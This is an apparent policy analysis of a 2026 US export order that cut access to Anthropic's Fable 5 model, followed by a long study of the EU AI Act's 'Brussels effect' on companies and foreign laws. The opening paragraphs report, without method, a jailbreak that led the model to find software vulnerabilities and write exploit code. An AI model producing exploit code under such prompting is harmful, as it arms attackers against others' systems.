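Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The concern came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

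Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, no developer could release anything new. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic later tested other models on the single exploit, and all of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce it.

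On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical case, because it named the models it had compared and the government published no evaluation. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 protects very little. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not say what the evaluation had found.

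Anthropic's conduct before the order is harder to judge. Within weeks it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That gives Sacks's complaint some support, if Anthropic did refuse to act when officials first asked. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concern and whether the company had received the evidence and a chance to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

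Some observers saw the export order as further punishment of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted in March after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, people will eventually believe it.

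### How allied governments reacted

The order applied equally to allies and adversaries. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure that they needed to control better, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reports that, within days, G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick that would let allied nations or companies use the most advanced American models. A European Commission spokesman said that any solution should not discriminate against partners. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help shape such controls instead of having them imposed (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

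The legal scholar Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warned against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. That seems right, since American customers lost the models too. But a bank in Paris that had built its work around Fable 5 lost access regardless of what the US government intended. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other countries' products, even inferior ones. This would undercut the Trump administration's strategy of spreading American AI abroad.

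### Compared with a rule on market access

The EU's AI Act can also lead to the withdrawal of a model, but it gives a developer more warning and more choice.

| | US export order of June 2026 | EU AI Act's rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses the model | All users, American and foreign | Users in the EU, if the model leaves that market |
| Can the developer leave? | No, and sending the model abroad would itself need a licence | Yes, by giving up its EU business |
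| Notice | 90 minutes, in a private letter | Published duties, with a year before fines began |
| Ways to object | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, with the order already in force | A hearing before any fine, then the EU's Court of Justice |

An is-informed letter also involves fewer officials than an ordinary licence decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The four House members had asked whether this was lawful, because the 2018 Act requires an interagency process and public notice for identifying emerging technologies.

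Export orders also differ from market rules in whom they affect. Residents who lose a model because of their own country's market rules can complain to the government responsible, but an export order normally takes the model from foreigners, who have no vote in the country that issued it. The order can also shut the developer out of every foreign market at once. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. An export order might also stop a developer from giving the EU's AI Office the access it needs to evaluate a model.

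### Why a rule for some users removed the product for all

A product is indivisible when its maker cannot practically supply it to some customers and withhold it from others. Developers can geofence a service because they can check where a connection comes from and where the customer pays. Nationality is much harder to check, because an Indian engineer in Texas connects to Anthropic's servers in the same way as an American at the next desk.

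Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many requests arrive through an API from a customer's internal tools or from automated agents, rather than from an identifiable person. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to get its business customers to check the nationality of every employee whose work reached the model, which it could not do in 90 minutes.

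Once Lutnick named approved organisations in the second letter and included their foreign staff, Anthropic could serve them and keep everybody else out, so the model itself was not the obstacle. The worldwide shutdown resulted from a test based on nationality and a deadline that left no time to apply it. A future order could change either the test or the deadline. Anthropic has since amended its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, which might let it apply a future order to foreigners alone. Such an order would hurt fewer Americans, and the government would probably face less pressure at home to lift it.

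The repair Anthropic made to satisfy officials in Washington also applied worldwide. All Fable 5 users now have the new classifier, which blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

### Orders and rules since June

No second export order on access to a model had become public by early December 2026, but there may have been others, since is-informed letters are private. The government has also limited access to a model without an order. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

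Commerce has also not written a general rule on who may use American models. Its main new rule, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS attached this control to the export of the chips, so it did not have to treat remote use as an export.

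The same rule deleted the control-list entry for model weights. That entry came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule was never enforced, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). American developers therefore have no published standard for when a model is too capable to offer abroad, although Commerce can still send any of them a letter like the one Anthropic received.

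## The Brussels effect through company behaviour

Anthropic trained a classifier to satisfy officials in Washington and deployed it for every Fable 5 user, including those in countries whose governments had never raised the problem. EU rules can spread similarly when a company changes its product to meet them, decides that a second version for everyone else is not worth the trouble, and sells the European version everywhere.

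The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies apply EU rules worldwide although no other country requires it. When other countries adopt laws modelled on EU rules, that is called the de jure effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). It extends an older idea, the California effect. California is a large market with strict consumer and environmental rules, and companies that adapted their products to those rules often found it cheapest to sell the same products in other American states. Bradford argues that most companies would prefer laxer rules and follow the EU's only because the alternatives cost more.

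The Brussels effect begins when an American developer that documents its model because it sells the model in Germany also changes what it gives a customer in Brazil. The documentation for Germany falls outside the definition because the AI Act applies to the developer directly.

### Bradford's five conditions, applied to frontier models

Bradford lists five conditions for the effect in *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the original article. Siegmann and Anderljung were the first to apply the idea fully to AI, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They studied the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no special duties for general-purpose models. They thought the effect was likely for some of these models, depending on whether lawmakers added such duties and whether compliance required changes early in a model's development.

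Lawmakers did add them. Most of Siegmann and Anderljung's other predictions concern high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Nobody can properly test those predictions yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for these systems.

Bradford starts with market size, especially the share of a company's business that comes from the regulated market. An EU directive on scrapped cars had little influence on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many there, adapted to it. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market, based on its share of world output (15 per cent), Europe's share of AI spending (about 20 per cent) and the EU's share of the software market (about 22 per cent). These figures date from 2021 and 2022, so they are only a rough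 guide now, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still lose a lot of business by leaving the EU.

The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Siegmann and Anderljung had doubts about the EU's capacity. The Commission expected each member state to hire between one and 25 people to enforce the Act, and enforcement of the GDPR had been slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98 per cent of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

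The final Act avoids part of this problem by having one central body, the AI Office, enforce the rules for models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce those rules. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Enforcement has started quickly, though a request for information is a much milder measure than a fine.

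Third, the rules must be strict, because a product that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the laxer ones too. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to regulate AI more strictly than the United States, and its rules are stricter than US federal law. Strictness alone is not enough, since global companies do not apply China's rules on political content elsewhere, even though they are stricter than Europe's. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford attributes this to technology companies wanting customers to associate them with European values rather than Chinese censorship. Siegmann and Anderljung add that many global companies already make separate products for China.

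When one country is stricter on one point and another country on a different point, a company that cannot separate its markets may have to follow the stricter rule on each. Bradford notes that the combined rules can be stricter than anything a single regulator wanted.

The fourth condition is that whatever the EU regulates cannot easily move away. Product-safety rules meet this condition because consumers do not emigrate to avoid them, whereas a heavy EU tax on financial transactions would send trading to other financial centres. Frontier developers could move their researchers and data centres out of Europe (most are outside it already), but the AI Act's rules for models would still apply to any model that enters the EU market. Developers can still withhold supply, however, and Siegmann and Anderljung warned that they might launch elsewhere first and bring their products to Europe late or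 not at all, as some have since done.

These four conditions only enable the EU to regulate foreign companies. For its rules to become global, the product must also be costly to divide. Bradford distinguishes several reasons why it might be:

- *Legal:* two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another.
- *Technical:* a company may be unable to separate its service for Europeans from its service for everyone else.
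- *Economic:* two versions may be possible but too expensive.
- *Reputational:* a company may not want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection.

Siegmann and Anderljung refine the economic reason with the idea of a fork, the point in development at which the European version separates from the other one. A late fork is cheap. In 2019, for instance, Tesla limited its Autopilot driving software in Europe with an update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An early fork is expensive because the developer has to build much of the product twice. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars, and developers have since spent far more on single training runs, so few would pay for a second run just to avoid applying European rules to their American product.

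### Which duties a company can confine to Europe

The AI Act's duties require forks at different points, so some are much more likely to spread than others.

Duties that affect training, such as the copyright duty, are the hardest to confine to one jurisdiction. If a European newspaper has opted out of data mining, the developer's decision to include its archive in the training data or leave it out affects every copy of the model. A developer that wanted the archive only in its American model would have to train two models.

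Training rules do not always spread beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a rule requiring developers to train on European data would force them to make a separate model for Europe. They worried that one clause on high-risk systems in the 2021 draft of the AI Act could be read as such a rule.

Developers can confine many deployment duties to Europe at little cost. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated images, video and audio to carry labels and machine-readable markings (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). A developer can show the chatbot notice only to people who connect from European internet addresses. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a rule like this to spread only if customers elsewhere saw the notice as a sign of honesty.

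Markings inside the content are harder to limit to one region, because files cross borders. Someone in Texas may generate a picture that ends up in a Portuguese advertisement, which could bring the system under the Act. Marking everything may be safer than guessing where each picture will go. Anthropic plans to watermark the text that future Claude models generate, and it may end up doing so worldwide for the same reason.

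A developer could switch on a safety filter only in Europe, but a filter against bioweapons that worked only there would do little to protect Europeans, because an attacker could use the model from outside Europe. The duty to reduce systemic risk is therefore difficult to meet one region at a time.

A duty to publish has worldwide effect as soon as the company complies. Anyone can read the public summary of training data that the Act requires, and hiding it from Americans would take more work than letting them see it. But publication alone doesn't make models better, since a developer can publish an accurate summary of its training data without changing the data.

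Developers choose who else gets the documents they write for a regulator. Developers of the most advanced models must, if they have signed the Code of Practice, give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes how they tested a model and what risks they found. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a compliance team can write this report for Europe alone, or write it so that regulators elsewhere can use it too.

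Christoph argues that the AI Office could influence this choice by setting a common format for reporting the version tested, the evaluators' access, their methods and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the results without repeating the tests. If every country designs its own form, the team may have to prepare five different packages. Christoph expects countries that import AI to be the most willing to accept European paperwork, since countries with their own AI industries may prefer to develop their own evaluators.

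The code also covers how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company normally has one board and one safety department, so it would be odd to assign these responsibilities for European sales only.

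Siegmann and Anderljung also expected rules on internal processes to spread, because most of the cost comes at the start. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and 71,400 euros a year to maintain. Such rules can also have an indirect effect. If a European risk review finds a fault, an American court may later ask why the company did not fix the same fault at home. Siegmann and Anderljung admit that a cautious company might instead keep its European product and risk team separate, so that a fault found in Europe is not evidence of a fault in what it sells elsewhere.

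### When a company applies the rules worldwide, splits its product or leaves

Siegmann and Anderljung treat the decision as a comparison of profits. A simplified version needs only four amounts:

- *e* is the cost of complying with the rules in the EU.
- *w* is the extra cost of applying them worldwide, including sales lost to customers who like the compliant product less.
- *v* is the cost of keeping a separate EU version, including the cost of working out which customers should get it.
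- *p* is the company's profit from the EU before it pays any of these costs.

The company applies EU rules worldwide if *w* is below *v* and *e* + *w* is below *p*. It splits its product if *v* is below *w* and *e* + *v* is below *p*. Otherwise it leaves the EU market.

Suppose a developer makes a profit of 1 billion euros a year, 15 per cent of it from the EU, so *p* is 150 million. A smaller competitor makes a profit of 50 million in the EU. The table uses invented costs, in millions of euros.

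| Case | *e* | *w* | *v* | *p* | Cheapest way to stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on training, large developer | 40 | 20 | 100 | 150 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Applies the rule worldwide and keeps 90 |
| Rule on the user interface, large developer | 40 | 30 | 5 | 150 | 40 + 5 = 45 | Splits the product and keeps 105 |
| Rule on training, smaller developer | 40 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Leaves, because staying would lose 10 |

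The smaller developer earns 50 million in Europe and could afford the 40 million it would cost to comply there alone. It leaves because it cannot limit compliance to Europe, and applying the rule worldwide costs another 20 million. The difficulty of offering a separate version of a model in Europe therefore helps spread EU rules among companies with large European profits, but it can also drive companies with small European profits out of the market.

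The size of *w* depends on the kind of work a rule requires. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether a million people use it or a billion, while the cost of human review rises with the number of customers. A 2021 estimate put the number of content moderators working for Facebook at 15,000 to 35,000, and a rule that required staff on that scale would be expensive to extend worldwide. *w* can also be negative if customers elsewhere prefer the compliant product. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand, for example, treat the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets European safety rules, as a sign of quality. When *w* is negative, a company would apply the rules everywhere even if a separate version cost nothing.

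The simple version leaves out a developer's option to stay in the market and ignore the rules. Suppose the large developer has a turnover of 5 billion euros, which makes the highest fine under the AI Act's rules for models 150 million. If the Commission also forced its model off the market, the developer would lose its European profit of 150 million as well. Complying with the training rule costs 60 million, a fifth of the 300 million it could lose. A developer that cared only about money would comply only if it thought its chance of being caught and punished was above 20 per cent. Regulatory capacity matters so much to Bradford's theory because it affects that chance.

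With no risk of a fine under these rules until August 2026, some developers did not fully comply. Earlier this year, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that some had published only a paragraph or two about their training data, far less than the Act requires.

A real company also makes the decision separately for each rule. The same developer may respect opt-outs worldwide, show its chatbot notice only in Europe and hold back one feature altogether. Some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

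### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and by 1 August Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
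| Not on the list | Meta; Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot |

Meta publicly refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. Refusing does not exempt a company from the Act. The Commission says that xAI must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta is in the same position on everything that applies to its models. (The EU has a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed.)

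The list of signatories is good evidence that the EU market matters to American developers. The leading ones except Meta accepted at least the safety chapter, although the US federal government has no comparable rules. The list is weaker evidence of a Brussels effect. Signing gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with a law that already binds them, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In terms of the example, signing reduces *e*, but it does not commit a company to treating customers outside the EU the same way as customers inside it.

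The absence of Chinese developers fits the theory fairly well. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect was unlikely to reach China, because its big technology companies mostly sold at home or already had separate products for foreign markets. Chinese laboratories have since released open-weight models that Europeans can download, which brings those models under the Act. But a company that gives its model away in Europe may have little profit to lose there.

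### Whether safety frameworks changed worldwide

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models and deciding what to do if one proves dangerous. Model reports, often called system cards, give the test results for a particular model. If the code had caused a Brussels effect among frontier developers, it should be visible in these documents.

Public evidence on this is limited. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the EU AI Act's GPAI Code (Daws, 2026). A company can write such a document by changing its practices to fit the code or by matching its existing practices to the code's commitments. Only a change in practices would be a Brussels effect, and alignment alone does not show whether one occurred.

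Leading developers also published their first safety frameworks before the AI Act entered into force: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that some Google, Microsoft and OpenAI models already met many of the draft Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The influence may have run partly from companies to the EU, with the code's independent drafters turning the leading companies' existing practices into a standard for the rest.

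American law is another possible cause. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If OpenAI revised its framework this year and applied the new version to all its models, it may have been complying with the law of its home state. The revision would then not count as a de facto Brussels effect, which covers only changes that no other country requires.

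The Brussels effect is easier to detect in duties with no close American equivalent. The copyright opt-out is probably the best test, because no general US law requires developers to respect such requests. If a developer began excluding opted-out European publishers' work from its training data, and sold the resulting model in the United States as well as Europe, neither SB 53 nor the developer's earlier safety practices would explain the change. The code's four risk responsibilities could provide a similar test if companies created new posts to cover them after signing.

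Developers usually sell the same underlying model in every region, so any changes they made to it in training probably reached users worldwide. It is harder to show that they made those changes because of the EU.

### The Thomson Reuters Foundation data

The widest survey of company behaviour comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company. It collected more than 100,000 data points on 2,973 companies of all kinds, not just AI developers. It found that 47 per cent of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the Foundation describes this as evidence of a Brussels effect that is visible but not yet broad.

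Only 13 per cent of the companies, about 390, had any formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53 per cent, or roughly 205, cited the Act. About 96 of the companies citing it (47 per cent) were outside the EU, which is around 3 per cent of the whole sample. About 34 of those 96 (35 per cent) were American, and just over half of the American companies were in information technology.

The Act binds many foreign companies, as Hajdari's article explains. The location of companies' headquarters therefore does not support the article's opening claim that nearly half of those citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Many of the 96 are American technology and healthcare companies with substantial European sales, so they may cite the Act because it binds them. Counting them as examples of the Brussels effect would require evidence that they also follow it outside Europe.

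Citing a law is also much easier than complying with it. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the Foundation's data come from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, so they record what companies say about themselves. A company may mention the Act in its annual report because investors ask about legal risks or because a consultant supplied the wording.

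The survey also found that few companies had specific safeguards. Only 12.4 per cent of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how the review would operate. An earlier report on the Foundation's data found that 72 per cent did not assess AI's impact, according to Thomson Reuters. The non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight, but possibly only because large, well-run companies are more likely both to have these things and to mention the Act.

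The evidence is better for the GDPR, because one researcher looked at what people outside Europe received. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users two rights that the GDPR gives Europeans, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. A similar study of frontier models would compare what the same developer gives users in Ohio and in Austria, and check whether either changed after the EU's duties began in August 2025.

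## The Brussels effect through other countries' laws

EU rules can also spread when foreign legislatures model their own laws on them, which is called the de jure Brussels effect. These laws bind even companies that sell nothing in Europe. The usual example is the GDPR. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, says it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, among others.

Governments had a practical reason to copy the GDPR, because a country with similar protection could keep personal data flowing to and from the EU. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit. A Brazilian company that sells hiring software in Portugal must meet the Act's requirements regardless of Brazilian law, so Brazil would gain little by copying the Act.

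### How to recognise a copied law

Two parliaments can adopt the same rule independently. Labelling AI-generated pictures, for example, is an obvious response to deepfakes, so a country that requires it may not have copied the EU. Shared definitions, risk categories or duties are better evidence of EU influence when they match in details that legislators would be unlikely to choose independently, such as the same list of high-risk uses. The best evidence is a document, such as a committee report, showing that the drafters worked from the AI Act.

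Laws can also resemble each other because they share a source. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so a country outside the EU with the same wording may have taken it from the OECD. The drafters of California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice could both have drawn on the leading developers' existing safety frameworks, even though SB 53 became law less than three months after the EU published the Code.

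Italy and Norway had little choice about following the Act, so their alignment with it is not evidence that it persuaded them. Italy, whose 2025 AI law is aligned with the Act according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is an EU member state. Norway, which is writing the Act into its own law according to the think tank CEPA, belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt most EU market rules.

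### Five countries

| Country | Status in late 2026 | Likeness to the AI Act | Imitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | "High-impact" systems, a computing threshold, a domestic representative | Partly |
| Brazil | Bill approved by the Senate, still in the Chamber of Deputies | Risk categories | Yes, but not yet law |
| Peru | Law of 2023, with detailed regulations since 2025 | Prohibited and high-risk uses | Probably |
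| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Partly, and it failed |
| Japan | Law in force since 2025 | Very little | No |

*South Korea* adopted the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its inspections before launch, according to CEPA. A developer of a high-impact system files a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. The law has none of the EU's bans, and it comes with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies. Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so Korean officials seem to have looked at more than one foreign government's rules.

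Brazil is the clearest case of imitation. In *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), the law firm Covington describes Brazil's AI bill as modelled on the EU's AI Act. A drafting record would be stronger evidence, but the bill's 2023 text also sorted AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does.

The Brazilian bill has since moved away from its model, the EU AI Act. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* reports that the senator in charge loosened the duties for high-risk systems in November 2024 and, at the request of the national industry confederation, removed protections for workers. On copyright, the bill goes further than the EU. It would require developers to pay rights holders, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), while the AI Act requires only a policy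 that respects their opt-outs.

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved the AI bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but missed that date (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026), then postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). If deputies change it significantly, it must go back to the Senate (Barbieri Advogados, *Brazil's AI Act*). A new Congress with a far-right majority takes office in February, and Fleck and Martins expect it to make any technology regulation extremely hard to pass (*Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress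 Takes Office?*, 2026).

CEPA counts two AI laws in Peru that echo the EU's approach, and analysts warn that the country lacks the oversight to enforce them. Peru's main law dates from July 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force, so legislators could have borrowed only from drafts of the Act. The government's September 2025 regulations, which separate prohibited uses from high-risk ones, are better evidence of EU influence.

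Canada began work on its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, but the Canadian bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

*Japan* instead chose a law to promote AI research and use, according to Stanford HAI. The act provides for a national plan and a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. It gives companies a general duty to cooperate but sets no penalties.

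### Few imitators so far

CEPA concludes that the AI Act is inspiring few other countries. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Singapore have preferred lighter rules, as Japan has. CEPA cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who considers the Act too complex to copy because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the EU moved ahead of international work at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. The Act also makes companies pay for assessments before they can sell their products, which puts off governments that want more AI start-ups.

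The EU AI Act could still influence more countries, partly because it entered into force only in August 2024. CEPA accepts that a disaster, such as a death caused by a self-driving car, could lead governments to look for a ready-made law. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that, like the Act, sorts systems by risk. Switzerland has decided against copying the Act but wants its own rules to be compatible with it, so that Swiss companies are not at a disadvantage.

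The de jure effect is already widespread if it includes every government that takes the AI Act into account, but almost any new AI law would confirm a theory defined that broadly. The number of AI laws a country passes doesn't show EU influence either. Stanford HAI found that the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 country, and hardly anyone would attribute those to EU influence. Under the stricter test of whether laws borrow the Act's content, CEPA's conclusion still looks right, because the clearest imitation is an unfinished bill and the most developed foreign law took only parts of the Act.

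### The AI Act as one experiment among several

Crum thinks experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, fits the AI Act better. It applies when several governments face the same problem, nobody knows which rules will work and no government can decide for the rest. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others' results and copies what seems useful. Their laws may converge over time, or stay different where conditions differ.

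Much of Crum's evidence comes from the Act itself. A few provisions are concrete enough to copy, such as the bans and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most others set up procedures and leave the substance to later standards and codes. The Act also combines two strategies, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and the Commission supervising general-purpose models. Crum takes this as a sign that the EU is keeping its options open, and doubts that another country would copy the whole arrangement.

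Crum also argues that a single world standard is unlikely because companies can easily adapt AI products to each country. They can do this with a hiring tool or a car, but much less easily with the underlying frontier model, because a second training run is expensive.

A foreign law that resembles the AI Act fits both theories, which Crum treats as two points on a spectrum. The test between them is whether the EU also learns from other countries. Under the Brussels effect, other countries follow the EU, which has no need to follow them. If Crum is right, EU officials should sometimes change their own rules because of results elsewhere.

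South Korea offers a test because its duties for high-impact systems have applied since January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's rules for high-risk systems begin. Crum's argument would gain support if the Commission used Korean results when writing its guidance, but it would look much more like a Brussels effect if Korea instead rewrote its law to match the EU's.

Neither has clearly happened yet. Korea's mixture of EU and American ideas looks like selective copying, but its parliament passed the law in December 2024, before any of the AI Act's duties applied, so members could compare texts but not results. The 47 recitals explaining the EU's July 2026 amendments don't mention any other country's experience with AI rules. The EU changed its law because of problems at home, which is only half of what Crum describes.

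### Simplification or retreat

Because the amendments postponed the high-risk rules, no foreign government can yet see how they work. Brazilian deputies are being asked to adopt a regime for high-risk systems that the EU itself has not yet applied. The delay may also damage the EU's reputation as a regulator, and Crum describes that reputation as one reason other countries copy the EU.

The European Commission proposed the amendments as a simplification, and EU legislators kept that argument in the adopted text. They say that delays in standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected, and that the changes do not reduce protection. Some changes remove duplicate rules. Makers of AI-controlled machinery, for example, will mostly follow the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add matching AI safety requirements by August 2028. The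 amendments are not purely deregulatory, since they also add two bans and strengthen the AI Office.

Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein are more critical. Their study, summarised in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, describes the EU's rules as a "rigidity trap". The EU spent so much political effort on a comprehensive law, they argue, that it finds removing parts easier than adapting them. The summary calls the recent changes a "partial retreat". The three prefer the American pattern, in which individual states regulate specific harms and can copy each other's successes. (The summary also says that a new act has replaced the AI Act, which is wrong, since the 2026 regulation only amended it.)

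The adopted text gives the critics some support. Companies once had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it. The postponement will also have effects after the new dates, because a high-risk system already on sale when the rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027, a month before the rules for such tools begin, could still sell new copies in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to qualify for the exemption.

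The claim of rigidity is less convincing, because the legislators can evidently add rules quickly when they agree on a harm. By July 2026 they had adopted the Commission's November 2025 proposal, with the two bans included.

The postponement does not apply to the duties on frontier models. It covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, on high-risk systems, while the duties for general-purpose models are in Chapter V. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amending regulation neither suspends nor defers the Chapter V duties. The legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding decision, but developers can still rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate.

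The postponement therefore weakens the case for EU influence over hiring software and medical devices much more than over frontier models. But other countries have copied little of Chapter V so far. Of the laws in force in the five countries, only the South Korean law ties duties to the computing power used to train a model.

### Pressure from Washington

Bradford's conditions concern markets and regulators but don't cover threats of retaliation by a foreign government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. These disputes were mainly about platforms and taxes, but Crum reports that American pressure, together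 with similar calls from European companies and politicians, also led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act.

It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the 2026 postponement, because European companies also wanted a delay and the standards were late. If that pressure had been the main cause, legislators would probably have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models, which fall largely on American developers. They kept those duties and widened the AI Office's powers. American pressure could still make the Office slower to impose fines.

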